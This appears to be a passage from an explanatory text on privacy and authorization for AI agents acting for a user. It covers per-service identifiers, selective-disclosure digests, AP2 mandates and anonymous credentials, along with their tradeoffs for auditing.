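The airline and the hotel can't match Alice by this field, but the server can still identify her in a dispute. The two companies may still be able to match her by her email address, her card number or a key. If the assistant uses one key for all its users, the key identifies only the assistant. If it gives each user a separate key to prevent mix-ups, services can use Alice's key to track her, unless the assistant also uses a different key for her at each service.

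Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving the trace a separate identifier for each service as well, or encrypting the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. When a request leaves a company, the list of earlier agents can be replaced with an opaque reference, which only that company can resolve. The airline then can't refuse an order based on which earlier agents were involved, and in a dispute it depends on the other company's records.

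Selective disclosure lets an agent show only part of a signed credential. The issuer signs a list of digests in place of the fields themselves, and computes each digest from a field and a random number *r*:

dᵢ = hash(rᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ)

To reveal the destination, the assistant sends that field with its random number, and the airline checks that they produce one of the signed digests. The random numbers prevent the airline from confirming a guess about a hidden field, such as "reason for travel: medical". The signature and digests are the same wherever the assistant presents them, so services could use them to link its visits unless it uses a separately issued copy of the credential for each one. Human Delegation Provenance doesn't allow fields to be hidden this way, because removing the principal from a token invalidates the issuer's signature. Dalugoda recommends opaque identifiers instead.

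The airline can enforce only the limits it can read. If Alice hides her 400-euro ceiling from the airline, somebody else has to compare it with the price. AP2 makes this possible by using two mandates and putting her budget in the mandate for the company that holds her card details.

Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it. For example, a token can let its holder read one journal until Friday without identifying the subscriber, although the issuer may be able to trace it. Anonymous credentials can prevent this tracing by using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it holds a current grant from a recognized issuer without showing the grant or its signature, so neither the service nor the issuer could link two uses.

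Anonymity makes withdrawal and auditing harder. Without an identifier, the journal's publisher can't check an ordinary list of cancelled grants or tell an auditor who authorized the access. Short-lived grants still limit access, and a serial number that the agent reveals only when it uses the grant can prevent a second use. Hiding Alice from the airline makes little sense when she books a flight, because her name has to be on the ticket. Anonymity would make more sense for the earlier fare searches, which no airline needs to connect with her.
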